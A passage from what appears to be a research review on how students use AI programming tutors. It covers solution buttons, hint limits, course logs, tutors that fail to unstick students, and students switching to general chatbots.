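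The rating came from an LLM and is a less direct measure than a count of solution requests. But it suggests a way to reduce executive help-seeking without making the tutor stricter. It also adds a possible reason why trials of hint styles find so little. A better hint may not help if the exercise is badly matched to the student.

The two groups completed almost the same number of exercises. Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to students with adaptive exercises spending more time and making more attempts. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation, but they randomized which exercises students received, not how much effort students made, so something else that the exercises changed could have raised both effort and scores. In a pilot with only 28 students, harder exercises seemed to help those who already knew some Python but not the others, which suggests that making everyone's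 exercises harder would not have worked.

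## Records from real courses

Students in a course decide whether to open the tutor, what to ask it and when to go elsewhere, whereas researchers running a trial decide which tool each student gets and usually watch for an hour or two. Logs and surveys from courses are therefore better than trials for measuring how much students rely on AI when left to themselves. They are worse for measuring the tutor's effect on learning, because students who use a tutor differently usually differ in other ways too.

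### A button that shows the solution

Most tutors described so far do not write the program for the student. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave students a button that lifted this restriction, and counted the students who pressed it.

The 12-week introductory programming course at a large Australasian university had 1,034 students. In one weekly lab, they had to write a C function that tests for prime numbers and repair two others, one that looks for repeated values in a list and one that adds up the numbers around a cell in a grid. A chatbot based on GPT-4o explained concepts and syntax but was instructed not to write code. After sending it a message, students could press "See Solution" to have the same model write and explain the program. Teachers demonstrated the button in class and told students they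 were welcome to use it.

Half of the 885 students who took part pressed it at least once. The exam marks in the table are averages over three supervised pen-and-paper exams.

| Exercises for which the student saw a solution | Students | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 73 |
| One | 160 | 72 |
| Two | 158 | 73 |
| All three | 122 | 66 |

Students who looked at one or two solutions did as well in the exams as those who looked at none. Only the 14% who looked at all three did worse. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were about twice as likely to be in that group as students in the top quarter.

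Pressing the button is very unlikely to have caused the seven-mark gap, since the three exercises together were worth 0.1% of the course grade. More likely, weaker students needed solutions more often. Some of the 122 may also have looked up solutions all term, which could have harmed them, but data from one lab can't establish this.

The 50% figure is also specific to this lab, because two features of the design made the button attractive. The instructions for the first exercise told students to begin by asking the chatbot to write the function, which it then refused to do. The chatbot also did not receive the text of the exercise, because the researchers wanted students to practise describing their problem. The prompt behind the button did include that text, so the full solution was based on more information than the chatbot's replies. Students used the button most on the prime-number exercise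 (39%) and the grid exercise (38%), and much less on the repeated-values exercise (17%).

Afterwards, 839 students explained their choice in writing. Those who did not use the button mostly said that seeing the answer would keep them from learning. Others said they had got enough help from the chatbot, and some thought that using the button was cheating, although the teachers had allowed it.

Among the students who pressed it most often, some said they were stuck or wanted to check their work. One asked the chatbot five or six questions first, then used the solution to check their thinking. Others were curious about a different way to write the program, were short of time, or admitted that they lacked self-control. "Don't give us the option to be lazy," one wrote. The researchers did not count how many students gave each reason, so the answers don't show how much of the use was executive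 help-seeking.

The timing data don't fit the students' explanation about deadlines very well. About half of the students used the button whether they started the lab five days early or on the last day. Only those who started on the day the lab opened used it less, at 35%. Weaker students did start later, and 52% of the bottom quarter's presses came on the last day, compared with 8% of the top quarter's. But starting late did not by itself make a student more likely to ask for a solution.

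Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a tutor could release the solution once a student has been stuck for a long time. If further research shows that some students ask for every solution all term, teachers could also use the button's records to find those who need help.

### Requests for code that the tutor should refuse

Students also ask for solutions when a tutor has no such button. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a Python tutor for business students at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria. The tutor draws its explanations from the course materials and replies with hints and questions. Students could use it for four weeks while doing their homework.

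The researchers sorted 304 of the students' requests. Students most often asked for an explanation of a concept (61 requests), but in 47 requests, or 15%, they asked the tutor outright to implement something. Another 31 contained only code. The true share of solution requests may be higher, because the researchers sorted only messages sent without the exercise or the student's code attached, and a student who wants a finished program has good reason to attach the exercise.

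In a survey of 39 students, most agreed that the tutor avoided complete solutions (an average of 4.18 out of 5). They were less sure they could turn its hints into their own solution (3.36), and they rated it only slightly better than ChatGPT for learning. Groher and colleagues conclude that a tutor can succeed by guiding students even when they first ask for the answer. The survey supports this as an account of students' opinions, but the study did not measure learning or count how often the tutor gave away a solution.

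Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, analyzed 142 student messages to PeteChat, a tutor at Purdue University in the United States, and its 142 replies. The messages came from a Python course in autumn 2025, before the researchers added restrictions on homework help. Students asked directly for a solution in 10 messages (7%). In another 19 (13%), they probed what the system would do, and the share was 22% when they were debugging homework. PeteChat gave a full solution in 6 replies (4%).

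Both numbers seem low for an unrestricted tool. In the German laboratory experiments with ChatGPT, 42% to 64% of messages asked for a solution. But PeteChat already tended to begin with hints, and the PeteChat messages came from only 31 conversations, so a few students could change the percentages a lot. The logs also contain little evidence that students used the hints. Li and colleagues found no message in which a student built on a hint, and only two in which a student reflected on their own work.

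### Teaching students to ask better questions

If students ask for solutions out of habit, a teacher might change the habit instead of the tool. Valle Torre and colleagues tried this with the Dutch high school class of 18 whose exam results came up earlier. The class used Juno, a chatbot in their programming notebooks, instructed to ask guiding questions and avoid giving direct solutions.

In the first six weeks, 19% of the students' messages were exercise questions copied into the chat. Students with a larger share of executive, solution-seeking messages tended to score much lower on the midterm exam (correlation −0.85). The share of instrumental messages had almost no relation to the score (−0.05).

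Valle Torre and colleagues describe executive help-seeking as detrimental to performance, but their data fit equally well with the explanation that students who understood little had no better question to ask. They adjusted for prior programming experience when relating the total number of messages to exam scores, but did not report doing so for the share of executive messages. In a second class of 19 students at another school, the correlation between executive messages and exam scores was only −0.26 and could have been due to chance.

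After the midterm, the researchers led a class discussion about the two kinds of question, and each student then reviewed their own messages with a researcher. Among the 14 students with data from both periods, the share of executive messages fell significantly. The order of events in the logs also changed. Before, students often hit an error, asked for a fix and pasted in the code Juno supplied, so Juno did not always withhold code. Afterwards, students more often had working code when they turned to Juno, probably to plan the next step.

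Average grades barely changed, but two students who changed how they asked for help had different results. "Mary" stopped pasting in errors and began asking about general methods, and her grade rose from 7.30 to 8.65. "Sam" went from 58% executive messages to 64% instrumental ones, but his grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. The researchers suggest that Sam lacked basic knowledge, and that asking better questions for a few weeks could not make up for this.

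It is also uncertain how much of the change in behavior came from the lesson. The share of executive messages also fell at the second school, which had no such lesson, though the decline was erratic and there were few messages in the later weeks. Students there lost interest in the chatbot and went back to asking their teacher.

### When stronger students ask for more hints

In the Dutch class, the weaker students probably asked the most, which would make a harmless tutor look harmful. But in the data science course where Phung and colleagues limited hints to five per question, stronger students asked for more hints, especially planning hints.

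Hints were voluntary, and 76 of the 102 students asked for at least one. They requested 411 debugging hints, 258 planning hints and 56 optimization hints. The typical student took 14 minutes to submit or ask for another hint after a planning hint, and 7 minutes after a debugging hint. Students also reopened planning hints more often. They may have thought harder about planning hints, but a student with a plan still has to write the program, while a student with a debugging hint may need to change only one line.

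Students who asked for a planning hint on a question were significantly more likely to solve it than students who asked for no hint. There was no such overall link for debugging or optimization hints. When the researchers grouped students by how many attempts they had needed on the first assignment, only the strongest third did significantly better with hints than without.

This is weak evidence that planning hints help. Students who plan before writing code are likely to do well with or without hints, and Phung and colleagues say such habits could explain both the hint requests and the results. They also suggest that weaker students may give up sooner, or get less out of hints phrased as questions. Grades averaged above 92% because students could resubmit, so hints had little room to raise them. The students were mostly adults in an online master's programme, with an average age of 32.

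Some students chose the wrong kind of help. Weaker students who asked for optimization hints on easy questions were less likely to solve them, mostly because their code had a bug and they needed a debugging hint. A tutor that lets students choose the type of hint depends on their knowing what is wrong, and beginners often don't.

### Students who stay stuck

A quota on hints or a ban on solutions matters most to students who have used the help and are still stuck. *Closing the Loop* describes a later version of the same course, with 82 students. For each question, students could get at most one planning hint, three debugging hints and one optimization hint, and they could pass the problem on to an instructor if the AI hint didn't help.

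Students rated 146 of the 673 AI hints (22%) unhelpful but referred only 16 of those cases to an instructor. The records don't show where students turned in the other 130. An AI hint took about 20 seconds, while an instructor's answer took 13.5 hours on average. Students always kept coding while they waited, but they solved only a quarter of the problems before the answer came. Instructor feedback was wrong or insufficient about half the time. These were hard cases, so they are weak evidence about instructors in general, but they show that having an instructor as the last step after AI hints doesn't guarantee that a student will get unstuck.

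Ideally, a tutor would detect when its hints are failing and give more help. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, looked for this in 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor based on GPT-4o. The tutor helped university students plan solutions to multi-step problems. Its prompt contained four scripted questions with their correct answers, along with instructions not to solve the problem and to give increasingly specific hints after a wrong answer.

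The researchers counted a student as stuck when a message contained an error, sounded unsure or asked for help. The student recovered if the next message was a completely correct answer. The chance of recovery fell the longer a student had been stuck:

| Messages in a row for which the student had been stuck | Recovered with the next message |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7% |
| 2 | 32.6% |
| 3 | 26.2% |
| 6 or more | 18.8% |

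Part of this fall occurs because students who can recover easily do so early, so those still stuck after six messages are the weaker ones or have the harder problems. But the tutor's choices also seem to matter. After a scripted question had failed, 28% of students recovered when the tutor asked another scripted question, compared with 40% when it addressed the student's mistake. The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. It may also overstate the benefit of addressing mistakes, because a tutor can do so only if the student has attempted an answer, and such students may know more than those who write "I don't understand".

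In a fifth of the sessions, students left early without reaching the calculation. These students mostly got stuck on repeated questions about which concepts the problem involved. When a student could not name the concept, the tutor tended to ask about concepts again. The prompt told the tutor to become more specific, but this did not reliably move these students forward.

To see what the chemistry tutor's prompt contributed, Ahtisham and colleagues took 150 moments when a student was stuck and generated replies from two simpler tutors. The first had no restrictions and gave a direct answer in 51% of replies. The second was told only to guide the student and not give the answer. It asked a follow-up question every time and never gave even a partial answer. The chemistry tutor's real replies were much more varied. For example, one student thought the average mass of a mixture of two kinds of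 cobalt atom was greater than the mass of either kind. The second tutor asked two more questions, while the chemistry tutor explained that a weighted average lies between the two values and then asked the student how to use that fact.

The simpler tutors ran on a newer model, GPT-5.6, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison illustrates how simply banning answers can lead to endless questioning. It also suggests that counting failed rounds, as CoMeT does, works better than letting the model judge when to stop asking questions.

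A tutor could also use what the student does outside the chat. Barron and colleagues compared their usual programming tutor with a version whose prompts took the student's recent activity into account. Students did no work of their own in 50.0% of the gaps between questions with the usual tutor, and in 20.7% with the new version. The comparison is preliminary and did not test learning, but it is one of the few direct signs that changing the tutor can make students do more between requests.

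### What students do after a reply

Researchers can use logs of ordinary ChatGPT to see which kinds of reply keep students working. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) uses StudyChat, a public collection of conversations from an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The 203 students had already taken the basic programming courses, so they were not novices.

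An LLM labelled 16,851 replies by style and judged whether the student's next message was productive, for example because the student applied the reply or asked a meaningful follow-up question. It also judged whether the problem was still unresolved. Its labels matched two researchers' labels 82% of the time.

| What the reply mainly did | Productive next message | Problem unresolved |
|---|---|---|
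| Checked the student's work | 82.4% | 1.4% |
| Explained, then answered | 79.5% | 2.7% |
| Wrote code | 78.1% | 5.4% |
| Gave steps in order | 78.0% | 3.2% |
| Gave a partial hint | 76.9% | 5.8% |
| Diagnosed a bug | 74.8% | 11.6% |
| Gave the answer with little explanation | 62.7% | 8.9% |

Bare answers did worst, but hints did no better than code. The style of the reply explained very little of what students did next overall, though it mattered more when they were confused or overloaded. When a student was very confused about a bug, the problem stayed unresolved after 15.0% of bare answers, compared with 8.3% of other replies. When a student seemed overloaded, confusion eased after 28.6% of replies with a partial hint, compared with 19.8% of those without one.

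These figures don't show which style teaches best, because ChatGPT's style depended on what the student had asked. A student who asks the chatbot to check finished work, for example, is already doing well. Bare answers may also look worse than they are, because the researchers could count only replies that the student responded to. This leaves out students who got the answer and closed the chat. A student who pastes in generated code and asks for the next function could also count as productive, although a teacher might well call that over-reliance.

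Zamfirescu-Pereira, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *61A Bot Report*, found that an AI assistant for a first programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, saved students homework time and reduced demands on staff. They warned that even a carefully designed bot may not serve every teaching goal. Microsoft's *UC Berkeley enhances computer science education with Azure OpenAI Service* (2024) puts the saving at more than 30 minutes, but Microsoft supplied the service and has an interest in the result.

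A student who spends half an hour less on an exercise may have avoided fruitless searching or missed useful practice. In the iSnap trial, students with hints also finished their homework sooner and scored about the same on the quiz.

### Leaving the tutor for a general chatbot

All of these logs record only what students do in the tutor. When a student switches to a general chatbot, the tutor no longer protects their learning, and researchers can't see what they do there.

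Students who stop using the tutor are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 30 students in a class of 100 mainly want solutions, and 20 of them switch from the tutor to ChatGPT. Of the 80 students left in the tutor's logs, 10 mainly want solutions. The share who want solutions has dropped from 30% to 12.5%, so the tutor seems to have improved students' habits even though no student's habits have changed.

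There are signs of this in several courses. Teaching assistants in the course that used PeteChat told Li and colleagues that homework scores were often above 95% while exam performance fell, and that students pasted the assistants' advice into ChatGPT. Only two assistants gave interviews, so these are impressions rather than measurements. The students' messages to PeteChat contained few requests for solutions, so a researcher who read only those messages would have seen little reason to worry.

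*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* describes a "See Solution" button that was built partly out of worry that strict tutors drive students away. The study could not check whether the button kept students from leaving, because they had more than a week to do the lab and could use ChatGPT at any time. Valle Torre and colleagues asked students to use only Juno in class but did not enforce this. Even in the Florida trial, some of the students Eastwood and colleagues studied used another chatbot against the rules.

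Some students leave a hint-only tutor for reasons other than wanting the solution. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024) reports that 79% of survey respondents had used at least one AI tool in the course. The course's own tutors were the most popular choice, at 58%, which suggests that a large minority preferred something else. Most students complained that the tutors were slow, and some wanted more detailed explanations. Students in Linz also complained about slow replies. A hint-only tutor that is slower than ChatGPT gives even conscientious students a reason to switch.

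A "See Solution" button lets teachers see students' requests, but it also gives solutions to students who would not have gone looking for them. Whether the button is worthwhile depends on how many students would leave without it, which none of these courses measured.

### Study modes in general chatbots

General chatbots now have hint-giving modes, such as ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode. These modes tend to ask questions and explain step by step instead of answering at once. They have less information about the course than a tutor like Iris, but many students already use these chatbots.

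A study mode differs from a hint-only tutor mainly in that the student can switch it off and ask the same model for the program. This works like a "See Solution" button, except that no teacher can see who uses it. Results from the Australasian lab suggest that many students would use it at least sometimes and that weaker students would be more likely to use it heavily. But that lab involved three small exercises, and students who turn on a study mode have already chosen to learn that way.

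The evidence on whether students would keep such a mode on is therefore indirect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) includes comments from 25 instructors who had used AI tools in their courses. Thirteen said use was uneven or depended on the setting. One said some students used the tool a lot and the rest tried it once. Another found that students ignored it unless it earned them bonus points or was tied to a course requirement.

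The gain from Guided Learning in Sierra Leone came from lessons in which teachers led its use, so it doesn't show what students would do with the same mode at home, where a student with a deadline can turn it off or never turn it on. The Delft students who still asked themselves at home whether a question was worth a hint had first spent weeks with a limit they could not turn off.
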